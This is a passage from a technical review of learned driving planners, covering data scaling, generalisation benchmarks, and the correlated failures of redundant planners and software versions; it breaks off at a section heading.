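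Rebalancing by path raised scores by about 1% on nuPlan scenes where the other vehicles replay their recorded movements, and by 4–5% on scenes where they react. On interPlan, a benchmark that alters nuPlan scenes by adding, for example, pedestrians who step out suddenly, the score rose 18%, from 31.4 to 37.0. A different learned planner improved by a similar amount on interPlan when the team retrained it with the same weights. Even so, 37 is a low score, and a rule-based planner reached 41.

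Most of the improvement within nuPlan came from ordinary manoeuvres. Scores rose from 68 to 76 at the start of left turns and from 75 to 80 while waiting for pedestrians. Scores for following another vehicle fell from 86 to 81, though only 15 test scenes had that label. Some failures that seem to come from a lack of dangerous scenes may therefore come from too little training on turning and yielding, which the recordings already contained.

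### When every demonstration looks alike

A planner can train on many hazards and still learn only one response to each. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a planner on about 500,000 moments of driving by a rule-based expert in the CARLA simulator. When roadworks blocked the lane, the expert steered around them on nearly the same path every time. Because the planner takes a list of objects as input instead of camera images, the researchers could move the car or an obstacle and see how the plan changed.

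From a moderate distance, the planner steered round the roadworks correctly. When the car started closer, the planner changed lanes too gradually, and its planned path ran into the obstacle. The recordings contained no examples of a late swerve because the expert had never needed to make one.

Other tests gave similar results. The expert overtook an obstacle only when the oncoming lane was clear, so in the recordings the road was always clear when the car was turned. When the researchers rotated the planner's car by 10 to 15 degrees while traffic was still coming, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. In another scene, a parked vehicle pulled out in front of the car. The planner correctly slowed as it got closer, but from less than six metres away it planned to drive on at 36 km/h. After a collision it often kept accelerating.

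For most of these failures, the missing examples are dangerous scenes that a good driver could record without hitting anything, such as a late swerve or an abandoned overtaking manoeuvre. Behaviour after a crash is different, because a planner can hardly learn to stop after a collision from data without collisions. Small random shifts in the car's position during training, which are meant to teach recovery, did not prevent these problems.

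The explanation is plausible, but Gerstenecker and colleagues did not test it by retraining the planner on a more varied expert. They did retrain it without any recordings from the simulated town where they tested it. Those recordings made up almost 40% of the data, and the team repeated the remaining ones to keep the total the same. The driving score fell from 28.6 to 13.4, compared with about 62 for the expert. Familiar roads helped, but removing the recordings also removed a good deal of variety in the traffic situations, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

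Kieto widened the range of demonstrations in three stages. About seven minutes of manual driving produced a planner that followed the road but crashed in roughly one run in ten. Kieto then recorded several hours of more varied driving, and finally wrote a program that worked through every starting point on the map and kept a recording only after checking which way the car had turned. The planner from the last stage drove without collisions on empty roads. This is weak evidence that variety made the difference, because the last planner also had nearly 30 times as much data as the first, and the first planner's crash rate is Kieto's recollection, unsupported by published data. Kieto proposes a controlled comparison of 7 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 3.3 hours of driving data but has not yet run it.

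### Does more ordinary driving help?

The best evidence that more ordinary driving data keeps helping planners comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks of different sizes using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Failures in closed-loop simulation kept falling as they increased network size and the amount of data together. The simulated scenes came from a set the team had picked for being interesting and varied, so the improvement wasn't limited to empty roads. If a shortage of hard scenes were what held planners back, adding more ordinary driving should soon have stopped helping.

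This may not contradict the earlier Waymo result, in which ten times as much data made no difference, because Bronstein and colleagues kept the network and the number of training steps fixed, while Baniodeh and colleagues increased both along with the data. Their curve plots failures against total computation, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the data. In their analysis, the network should grow about one and a half times as fast as the dataset.

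The paper also defines failure broadly, counting any scene in which the planner causes a collision or travels much further or much less far along the route than the human did. A planner could therefore improve on this measure mostly by matching human pace, and the paper does not report collisions separately or give results for rare scenes. The curve fits better with a constant added, which would mean that some failures remain however much computation is used. The paper notes that ordinary driving, such as going straight, dominates the data, and it leaves open whether the network would learn more from fewer examples if the scenes were harder.

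For *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at Nvidia trained planners on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. Open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. In closed-loop simulation, the distance the car drove before leaving the road stopped improving at about a kilometre, which it reached with 256 hours of data.

The test used two motorway scenes with hardly any traffic, so missing rare events do not explain this plateau. State drift is a more likely reason for a car to leave an almost empty motorway after a kilometre, and Naumann and colleagues suggest adding recovery examples. The simulated images also differed from real ones, but training on altered images to reduce that difference did not help.

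In their open-loop tests, the planner was less accurate in turns and lane changes, which were rare in the data, than in lane keeping. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the recordings, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. With all 8,192 hours of training data, the planned position three seconds ahead was off by an average of 0.88 metres when keeping lane, 1.73 metres in turns and 1.54 metres in lane changes. Lane changes also improved more slowly than lane keeping as data was added. A network with about 70% more parameters needed only 1,815 hours to plan lane changes as accurately as the smaller one did with 8,192, so a planner that seems to need more data may instead be too small. For the smaller network, the researchers estimated that reducing the overall error by another 5% would take 273,000 more hours.

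The benefit of more data also depends on the type of planner. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) describes training planners on five CARLA datasets, each about twice the size of the one before. Planners that output a single trajectory improved more slowly after about 8,000 scenes. A diffusion planner, which builds trajectories from random noise and can represent several distinct options, did slightly worse on the smallest datasets but showed no sign of levelling off. One possible reason is that a single-trajectory planner averages between options when, for example, some drivers pass a sofa on the left and others on the right. The added recordings were short routes with one traffic event each, so they had far more variety per hour than ordinary driving.

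Only one of these scaling studies compared the two kinds of data directly. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses about 30,000 hours of real driving, sorted into 23 types of scene. Adding recordings of chosen rare types improved the planner more efficiently than enlarging the whole dataset. This is consistent with the Waymo scaling result, because ordinary driving can keep improving a planner that is large enough to use it even if rare scenes help more per hour. Rare scenes are expensive to find, so some researchers now generate them, as in *OpenLongTail* (2026).

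### Rare scenes driven well, and failures

The Waymo selection experiment used failures only indirectly. Other planners' collisions helped the team find hard segments, but the recordings showed how the driver got through them, so in that respect the planner learned from examples of safe driving.

However, the training combined behaviour cloning with driving in simulation. A second network learned to tell the planner's driving from the recorded driver's, and the planner was penalised whenever that network could spot the difference. A planner that drove into another car in a hard segment could therefore learn from the mistake. Hard segments may have helped because they offered more examples of safe driving to copy, or because they gave the planner more chances to fail and learn from it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and Bronstein and colleagues tested no other training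 method.

Several of the other planners had some recovery examples too. Codevilla and colleagues occasionally pushed the expert's steering off course and kept only its corrections for training. Wang, Taş and colleagues randomly shifted the car's position, heading and speed. Every version of the planner within a study had these examples available, so they can't explain the differences between versions.

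A direct test of whether training on failures helps would compare two planners trained for equally long on the same hard scenes, with the recorded drivers' safe responses. The second planner would also train on trajectories that end in a collision and are labeled as collisions. If it then drove better than the first in new hard scenes, the improvement could be attributed to the failures. None of the experiments above made this comparison. They do show that a planner can get better at hard scenes with no crashes in its recordings, which is evidence against the strong claim that it must see failures to improve.

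## Tests of trained planners on unfamiliar scenes and disturbed control

Researchers usually test a planner on new recordings from the same cities as its training data. To see how it handles unfamiliar situations, they can test it in new cities, add obstacles to familiar streets, or disturb the car's steering and acceleration. Canevaro and colleagues tested the same five planners in new cities and under disturbed control, which makes theirs the most useful single comparison.

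### Five planners in new cities

The new scenes come from drone recordings of traffic in Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco. Canevaro and colleagues converted them into 1,182 scenarios for the nuPlan simulator. In each, the planner takes the place of a recorded car for 15 seconds. The streets have many more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's, and some scenes include pedestrian areas and car parks. Drones also record people whom a car's sensors would miss, such as someone behind a parked van. Those people are absent from a simulation built from car recordings, so a planner that leaves the recorded path can drive through where they were without losing points.

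PlanTF, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner learned by imitating nuPlan's human drivers, and PLUTO also corrects its plans with hand-written rules. PDM-Closed consists only of rules. It simulates driving along the lane at several speeds and sideways offsets, then chooses the combination that scores best. CaRL, from the paper of the same name (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), learned by reinforcement learning in simulation. None of the five was trained on the drone scenes. In the results below, the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

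| Planner | Score on nuPlan | Score in new cities | Scenarios without an at-fault collision | Distance covered, compared with the recorded driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 34.00 | 86.04% | 36% |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 36.74 | 88.98% | 39% |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 37.49 | 78.93% | 49% |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 48.07 | 89.25% | 50% |
| CaRL | 93.87 | 72.57 | 89.25% | 83% |
| Recorded driver | 96.39 | 90.71 | 100% | 99% |

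PDM-Closed lost 45 points, nearly as many as the three imitation planners, which lost between 50 and 56. PDM-Closed uses no training data, so a lack of examples can't explain its loss. Much of the imitation planners' loss may therefore come from the difficulty of the scenes rather than from imitation.

### More progress, about as many collisions

CaRL and PDM-Closed avoided at-fault collisions equally often, and PLUTO did so in about three fewer scenarios. CaRL's lead comes mostly from progress. A scenario scores zero if the car covers less than 20% of the recorded driver's distance. CaRL covered at least that much in 91% of scenarios, PDM-Closed in 67%, and PLUTO and PlanTF in about 53%. Canevaro and colleagues' figures clearly show unsafe failures only for Diffusion Planner, although they describe the imitation planners as a group as prone to them.

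Progress still matters when comparing safety, because a car that barely moves meets few hazards. CaRL drove much farther than PDM-Closed with the same share of collisions, so it had roughly 40% fewer collisions per unit of distance.

Even that advantage was weaker in a second round of tests, where a simple rule made the other vehicles follow their lanes and brake for the planner's car. CaRL's score hardly changed, at 70.27, while PLUTO's rose to 63.03. CaRL avoided at-fault collisions in only 84% of scenarios, against 90% for PDM-Closed. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that the rule-controlled vehicles left PLUTO more room. The traffic model can also affect how rule-based planners compare with learned ones. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the rule-controlled vehicles with more realistic ones, learned planners improved and rule-based planners lost some of their advantage.

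The results also depend heavily on one town, Sindelfingen, which supplies 490 of the 1,182 scenarios. PDM-Closed scored 27 there, compared with 74 for CaRL. Across the other four cities, weighted by number of scenarios, PDM-Closed averaged about 63 and CaRL about 72, so excluding Sindelfingen shrinks the gap from 24 points to 9. In Munich the two were within a point of each other. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner scored only 40 and 37 in San Francisco, even though most of nuPlan's recordings come from American cities, so German road habits don't fully explain the low scores.

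### Pushing the car off course

The test of state drift uses nuPlan's familiar scenes but disturbs the car. At every step, the simulator adds a random error to the commanded acceleration and to the commanded rate of steering. In one version the errors are independent, so a push to the left is as likely to precede a push to the right as another to the left, and they partly cancel out. In the other version the errors are correlated over time, as they would be in a crosswind:

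next error = previous error − 2 × previous error × Δt + σ × √Δt × ε

Here Δt is the step length in seconds, σ sets the strength of the noise, and ε is a new random number at each step, usually between −2 and 2. With 0.1-second steps, 80% of each error carries over to the next step, and the error fades over about half a second. For the same σ, the correlated error is only about half as large at any one moment as the independent error, but it does more damage because it keeps pushing in the same direction.

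| Planner | No noise | Strongest independent noise | Strongest correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 51.97 | 42.69 |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 67.87 | 63.39 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 63.40 | 52.90 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 76.46 | 70.45 |
| CaRL | 93.87 | 88.40 | 87.08 |

These are averages over three runs. Under the strongest correlated noise, the standard deviation across runs is 4.9 points for CaRL and 7.5 for Diffusion Planner. Most differences between planners are larger than that. In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted from the centre of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed centred. Mild noise did little harm, with no planner losing more than six points at the weakest correlated setting.

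The imitation planners had trained on recovery examples made by shifting the car's position. Such examples train a planner to correct a single displacement, which may not prepare it for a push that continues while it is correcting. The result is evidence that these examples are not enough under strong noise, but it doesn't show how much worse the planners would have done without them. PDM-Closed lost 22 points too, presumably in part because its internal simulations assume that the car will follow the plan.

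Canevaro and colleagues also applied the noise in the new cities. They argue that noise and unfamiliar cities compound each other, but their results suggest otherwise. Under the strongest correlated noise, every planner lost fewer points in the new cities than on nuPlan, since a planner that already scores zero in many scenarios has fewer points to lose. Diffusion Planner dropped 7 points in the new cities, from 37 to 30, compared with a drop of 37 points on nuPlan.

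### Can CaRL's training on failures explain its results?

CaRL collided during training, whereas the imitation planners saw hardly any collisions. That difference may explain CaRL's results, but CaRL also differs from the imitation planners in other ways. It trained in closed loop, with both recorded and reactive traffic, so it had to deal with the results of its own errors. Its reward combines progress, safety and comfort, as the nuPlan score does, so it trained for nearly what the test measures. Canevaro and colleagues do not establish which of these differences matters, and they tested only one planner trained by reinforcement learning.

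PDM-Closed is a partial test of the reward's effect, because it also picks trajectories with a formula close to the nuPlan score. It still did badly in the new cities, so optimizing for that score is not enough to do well there, though it may help a planner flexible enough to drive around a parked van.

The scoring may also have favoured CaRL in the new cities. Canevaro and colleagues let a car leave the drivable area there by up to 3 metres instead of 0.3, and come within half a second of a collision instead of one second. Loosening the limits was reasonable, because under the standard ones the recorded human drivers' score fell from about 90 to 65. But looser limits help a planner that pushes through crowded spaces more than one that waits. The nuPlan noise tests kept the standard limits, so they are cleaner evidence for CaRL.

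### Familiar streets with new obstacles

In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) first looked for hard scenes within nuPlan. They found 51 validation scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. Twenty had simulation faults, such as a car that began the scenario off the road, and in 8 the other vehicles behaved in unrealistically dangerous ways. Another 13 showed basic planner mistakes, such as getting stuck at a stop line. The last 10 were collisions that the researchers attributed largely to how the simulator moves pedestrians and merging cars.

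The interPlan benchmark tests planners on altered scenes. It has 80 scenarios, ten of each of eight types. Five types add something to the road: a construction zone, an accident, jaywalking pedestrians, a parked vehicle the car can edge around, or a parked vehicle it can pass only by using the oncoming lane. The other three require lane changes in light, medium or heavy traffic. A planner that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero.

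| Planner | Type | Ordinary nuPlan scenes | interPlan, all 80 | The 50 scenes with obstacles or pedestrians | The 30 lane-change scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 50 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 55 | 10 | 0 | 26 |
| GameFormer | learned | 75 | 11 | 10 | 14 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 54 | 25 | 23 | 28 |
| DTPP | learned | 73 | 25 | 18 | 37 |
| IDM | rules | 77 | 31 | 13 | 61 |
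| IDM+MOBIL | rules | 75 | 31 | 17 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92 | 42 | 30 | 62 |

(The last two columns are averages of the published scores for each type.)

The rule-based planners did best overall, but IDM and PDM-Closed got much of their score from the lane-change scenes, even though neither can change lanes. They scored about 60 in those scenes for driving safely in the wrong lane. In the other 50 scenes, two learned planners did better than IDM. One of them, PDM-Open, ignores other vehicles, and it passed a parked car only because it had failed to follow a bend. Every planner except DTPP scored zero at the accident sites.

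Part of the problem is that PDM-Closed can choose from so few manoeuvres. Hallgarten and colleagues had a general-purpose language model with no extra training on driving choose between following the lane, merging, overtaking and waiting, while PDM-Closed worked out the details. The score rose to 53 with one language model but fell to 40 with another. In the scenes with jaywalkers, where the right response is to stop in time, the score stayed at 48 with every language model they tried.

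A larger imitation planner, STR2, also beat PDM-Closed's score of 42 on interPlan. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Motion Planners with Mixture of Experts for Autonomous Driving*, trained it on more than seven million nuPlan scenes, without reinforcement learning. The version with 800 million parameters scored 46.03, compared with 30.53 for PlanTF and 41.61 for PDM-Hybrid, which refines rule-based plans with a learned component. A version with 100 million parameters scored 42.13. But these results partly depend on rules, because STR2's own plan is only one of 21 candidates that a PDM-style procedure simulates and scores. STR2's lead over PDM-Hybrid is also equivalent to fewer than four perfect scenarios out of 80.

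Sun and colleagues also replayed the original human driving, which scored only 14.76 because the drivers had never faced the added obstacles. The benchmark therefore has no measure of how well a competent person would do.

A planner's score on ordinary scenes is a poor guide to how it handles altered ones. *ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar scores for Diffusion Planner and FlowDrive on one set of ordinary nuPlan scenes (89.87 and 91.21), but much lower and more widely separated scores on interPlan's altered scenes (24.71 and 36.96). The paper's own planner scored 38.35 on interPlan. Scores from different papers are hard to compare, however. *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports 57.25 for its own method and 52.90 for Diffusion Planner, more than twice the 24.71 that *ExecDiffuser* reports for Diffusion Planner.

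A planner can also improve on these scenes without training on any failures. In *G2DP*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) added a second network that predicts which parts of the road other road users will occupy, and steered a diffusion planner's trajectory away from those areas. They trained both networks on ordinary nuPlan recordings. The steering improved collision avoidance on interPlan by about ten points.

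### Waymo's long-tail scenes

WOD-E2E, Waymo's collection of rare situations, has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds. It tests planners open-loop, because realistic camera images for closed-loop driving would cost too much to simulate. Instead of comparing a plan only with what the driver did, Xu and colleagues had trained raters score three possible trajectories for each scene from 0 to 10. A plan that stays close to one of these receives that trajectory's rating, and the score falls quickly with distance:

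score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the plan's distance from the rated trajectory, divided by the distance allowed. At city speeds of 40 km/h or more, the allowance five seconds ahead is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres forwards or backwards. If the raters gave 10 to a trajectory that swerves around a sofa, and the plan ends up 2.7 metres to the side of that trajectory, d is 1.5 and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2. The final score uses the best match among the three trajectories and averages the results for three and five seconds ahead, with anything below 4 raised to 4.

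The best published planners now score about as well as the recorded drivers on this measure. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, reached 8.135 on the hidden test set, ahead of the 8.079 reported in *DriveMA* (2026). The recorded driving scores 8.13 on the validation set, according to *Poutine* (2025). Reinforcement learning makes only a modest difference. It raised Poutine's test score from 7.91 to 7.99, and *NativeDrive* (2026) reached 7.86 without it.

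Training on rare scenes also helped modestly. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a baseline planner on WOD-E2E's training segments, its score on an internal test rose from 7.14 to 7.22, and giving it more camera views added another 0.08. Difficult scenes still lower scores. The smaller of the two *DriveMA* planners scores 8.06 overall but 7.25 on scenes that people picked for their difficulty.

The high averages are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Even a plan that would hit the sofa scores at least 4, so a planner whose good plans averaged 9 could score 4 in 18% of scenes and still average 8.1. Xu and colleagues also asked raters to choose a moment when the recorded car had already begun to respond. A planner that receives the car's recent motion may therefore get a hint to brake or swerve, the same cue that misleads planners in causal confusion.

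Alpamayo-1.5 is the planner behind the 8.135 score, and its plans often hit a stationary obstacle in Cercola and colleagues' tests. Seo and Joa added a small controller that adjusts how strongly the model's written reasoning affects its plan, without retraining the model. The unmodified model already scored 8.24 on 358 validation scenes. In closed-loop simulation of other recorded drives, it completed 252 of 300 scenes without leaving the road or causing a collision, and 262 with the controller. The results don't contradict each other, because the tests use different scenes, but they show that a high open-loop average on rare scenes doesn't rule out a serious weakness.

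### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

An older study suggests that a planner can detect that a scene is unfamiliar even if it was never trained on failures. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained planners on driving by an automated expert in one CARLA town, then tested them on hills, roundabouts and unusually angled turns, all absent from the training data. Two existing imitation planners that had completed almost every route in a standard test succeeded in only 8% and 20% of roundabout attempts. A version of the weaker planner that received exact positions from the simulator never succeeded, so poor perception was not the main problem.

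Filos and colleagues then trained several copies of one network on different random samples of the same recordings. Each copy estimates how likely an expert would be to follow a given plan. These estimates tend to be similar in familiar scenes and to differ more in unfamiliar ones. For each method, the researchers collected 50 crashes and examined the estimates from four seconds before each one. Disagreement between the copies was a useful warning of a crash, but a single network's estimate was not.

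The copies can also help to choose a safer plan. Each copy rates how closely a plan resembles an expert's, and the cautious method picks the plan whose lowest rating is best. This raised success at roundabouts to 42%, from 20% with a single network of the same kind, and success on hills from 70% to 88%. Picking plans by their highest rating gave only 6% at roundabouts. Because the cautious method still failed in more than half of the roundabout tests, Filos and colleagues also had the car query the expert when disagreement was high, and its success rate rose as it learned from the answers.

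### A planner that carried over to new roads

Some planners cope with unfamiliar roads after training only on good driving. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues trained one on about 35 hours of simulated driving on the city streets and roundabouts of Parma, Italy. Flow matching is a relative of diffusion in which a network learns to turn a neutral starting point into a realistic plan in a few steps. The team kept only successful episodes, so the data had no collisions by the planner's own car, and collected extra examples of the rarer kinds of steering and braking.

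In closed-loop tests, the planner drove at its 40 training locations and at ten new ones, which included motorways and other city streets. Its average speed in training was about 23 km/h, while traffic on the motorways reached 90 km/h.

| | Familiar locations (400 episodes) | New locations (100 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 3.75% | 2.75% |
| Stayed on the road throughout | 93.75% | 98% |
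| Share of the route completed | 98.12% | 98.32% |

(A single set of 100 episodes can't produce a rate of 2.75%, so either that figure or the number of episodes must be slightly wrong.)

The planner did no worse in the new places, but Ceresini and colleagues point out that motorways are simpler, with fewer tight turns and close encounters. The car also kept less precisely to the centre of its lane at high speed. The simulator gave the planner a perfect top-down view, and no other planner took the same test, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from flow matching. On familiar streets, the planner struggled most with sharp turns, which were rare in its training data. It cut these turns and then overshot them.

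The Parma planner's results may differ from the roundabout results because motorway driving mostly takes gentle steering and keeping a distance. The planner had trained on both for hours, even though motorways were unfamiliar to it after training in a city. The roundabout required steering that was missing from the CARLA planners' training. If this explanation is right, a planner handles a new scene well when it has already learned the right response, and training on more successful driving can help if it includes the missing manoeuvres. This would also explain why so many planners on interPlan stopped behind a parked car that they needed to overtake.

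## Whether different planners fail in the same scenes

All but one of the planners that Hallgarten and colleagues tested scored zero at interPlan's accident sites. Similar training data could explain this for the learned planners but not for the rule-based ones, so some of the overlap must have another cause. One possible cause is that some scenes are harder than others. Even two planners with nothing in common will both fail more often in a hard scene than in an easy one, and this alone can produce far more shared failures than we would expect if their failures were independent.

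### Why separate teams can build planners that fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out for programs that separate teams write for the same task, and the argument carries over to planners. Imagine picking a planner at random from all those that developers might plausibly build, and write q(x) for the chance that it fails in scene x. If two teams work without any contact, their planners are two separate picks, and both fail in scene x with probability q(x)². Averaging over all the scenes that cars encounter gives

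chance that both fail = E[q²] = E[q]² + Var(q)

E[q] is the average of q(x), or the failure rate of a typical planner. E[q]² is the rate at which two such planners would both fail if their failures were independent. Var(q), the variance, measures how much q(x) differs between scenes. Unless all scenes are equally hard, the variance is positive, and assuming independence underestimates, on average, how often two planners fail together.

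Suppose half of all planners fail in each of the hardest 1% of scenes, and only 0.1% of planners fail in each of the others.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of one planner | 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 | 0.6% |
| Both fail, assuming independence | 0.00599² | 0.0036% |
| Both fail, from the formula | 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² | 0.25% |

The two planners fail together about 70 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Five in six of the first planner's failures happen in hard scenes, where the second planner fails half the time. Overall, the second planner fails in 42% of the scenes where the first one fails.

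In this model, a "hard" scene is any scene in which many planners fail, whatever the reason. The road may be icy, or every developer's recordings may lack similar scenes. If all developers switched to the same public dataset, q(x) would probably rise in the scenes that the dataset misses, and joint failures would become more common even if the average failure rate stayed the same. The formula therefore predicts joint failures without identifying their cause. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that the model's predictions depend on the variance, which is difficult to estimate, and treats the model as essentially conceptual.

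### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on the same million random tests and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

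Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of the tests. More than one program failed in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together in two of the tests.

The published counts also allow a rough estimate of how much a second program helps. A single program failed in about 700 of the million tests on average. Averaged over all 351 possible pairs, two programs failed together in about 13 tests, some 36 times as many as expected if their failures were independent. A second program would still have caught roughly 98% of the first one's failures, provided that something could tell which of the two was right. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) highlight this benefit and add that three-program systems using majority voting were on average about ten times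 as reliable as single programs, though some of these trios did worse than some programs working alone.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first also failed in all 37 of those tests. Students who shared a fault had often never met, and every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities.

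However, programs with the same mistake do not always fail on the same tests. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which causes errors when the computer rounds the numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

A program that fails in one situation may not fail in a nearly identical one. Littlewood and colleagues describe a follow-up in which researchers slightly changed inputs that had caused failures. Depending on the fault, the program failed again in 0% to 99% of cases. Two cars with identical planners never meet exactly the same scene, so how often they fail together depends partly on how wide a range of situations triggers the fault.

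Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Littlewood and colleagues report that every controlled experiment they knew of had a similar outcome, with several versions doing better than one on average. The programs were short and written by students, and a neural network's faults come from its data and training rather than from a programmer's misunderstanding, so we can infer little from the factor of 36 about the figure for driving planners. The experiment does show that separate development is not enough to make failures independent.

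### Designing planners to fail in different scenes

The formula changes if the two planners come from deliberately different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the earlier model to this case, in which each method has its own pattern of hard scenes. If we call the patterns q₁(x) and q₂(x), the same averaging gives

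chance that both fail = E[q₁] × E[q₂] + Cov(q₁, q₂)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if scenes that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Two different methods can therefore, in principle, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, which two random picks from the same pool cannot do on average.

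In the table, both methods have the same numbers as in the earlier example, and only the number of hard scenes they share varies.

| Hard scenes in common | Both planners fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25% | 70 times as often |
| Half | 0.126% | 35 times as often |
| One in ten | 0.026% | 7 times as often |
| None | 0.0011% | about a third as often |

Reducing the overlap helps in direct proportion at first, but even a small remainder keeps the rate well above what independence predicts.

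Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from a model of shared failures that minor differences in how teams develop their programs would do little to reduce the overlap. If this also holds for driving planners, two companies that train slightly different networks on the same recordings would probably gain little from using one network as a backup for the other. Pairing a learned planner with a rule-based one may work better.

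*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends varying the network design, training data and development tools for self-driving cars. It also advises developers to measure how failures correlate instead of assuming they are independent.

The overlap in planners' failures can change after every update. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that sorts internet traffic into normal sessions and attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but of about 170,600 test sessions, it got 784 wrong that it had got right before. If a camera system handles cases that a laser scanner gets wrong, retraining could improve the camera system overall and still make it fail in those cases.

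A backup planner also needs a way to take over at the right moment. In a nuclear plant, either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor, so one working system is enough. Driving has no equally safe default, since braking hard on a motorway can cause a crash. When two planners disagree, another component has to choose between them, and a wrong choice can cause a crash even if one planner had a safe plan. The formulas above don't account for these wrong choices.

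### Scenes made for one planner and tried on another

Several groups have looked for shared weaknesses by creating scenes in which one planner crashes and then testing other planners in the same scenes. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) started from recorded traffic. A search program repeatedly changed the path of one nearby vehicle, updated the laser scans to match and ran the driving system, keeping the path that led to the worst result. The new path had to be physically possible and could not cause a collision with the recorded driver's trajectory, so a safe trajectory always existed.

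The tests covered four driving systems. IL copies the human's trajectory directly, while NMP, PLT and P3 score different trajectories and choose one that scores well. The figures are the percentages of five-second plans that ended in a collision.

| Scenes | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.4 | 14.5 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| Made to defeat IL | 25.2 | 17.1 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| Made to defeat NMP | 24.9 | 42.2 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
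| Made to defeat PLT | 21.2 | 21.5 | 31.6 | 13.1 |
| Made to defeat P3 | 26.4 | 24.2 | 22.2 | 32.0 |

On average, the altered scenes raised the collision rate by 19 percentage points for the targeted planner and by 4 points for the others. The search hardly worked on IL, which crashed slightly more often in the scenes made for P3 than in those made for IL. Without IL, the increases are 24 and 7 points, so the other planners' increase was somewhat over a quarter of the targeted planner's.

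This limited transfer probably understates how much the planners' failures overlap on real roads. The search moves a vehicle to wherever one particular planner is about to go, and another planner may avoid it just by braking half a second earlier. A real obstacle, such as a sofa in the road, is in the same place whichever planner is driving. Limited transfer also matters for training, because scenes made for one planner may be less useful for another.

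The figures are also totals for each planner, so they don't show whether two planners crashed in the same scenes. Of the scenes made for P3, P3 crashed in 32.0% and NMP in 24.2%. The share in which both crashed could be anywhere from 0% to 24.2%.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Challenger*, came closer to measuring overlap. They generated camera images of vehicles cutting in, tailgating or overtaking on the wrong side, and checked that the recorded driver's trajectory was still safe. They kept only the scenes in which one of four end-to-end planners had crashed, then tested the other three on them. Another planner also crashed in a substantial share of these scenes.

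Each scene contains about 39 test moments, and a collision at any of them counts as a failure. A planner with an independent 2% chance of a collision at each moment would fail in 55% of scenes by luck alone. A high failure rate in the selected scenes is therefore evidence of a shared weakness only if it exceeds the same planner's rate across all the generated scenes. Two planners that failed in the same scene may also have crashed at different moments, for different reasons.

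Xu, Li and colleagues suggest that the training data caused some of the crashes. In one scene, the planner UniAD failed to yield to a car overtaking on the right, apparently because it predicted that the car would turn right, as cars in the right-hand lane usually do in the training recordings. Any planner trained on those recordings could plausibly learn to make the same prediction and fail in the same way, but the experiment did not test this by varying the training data.

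### Similar designs and different designs

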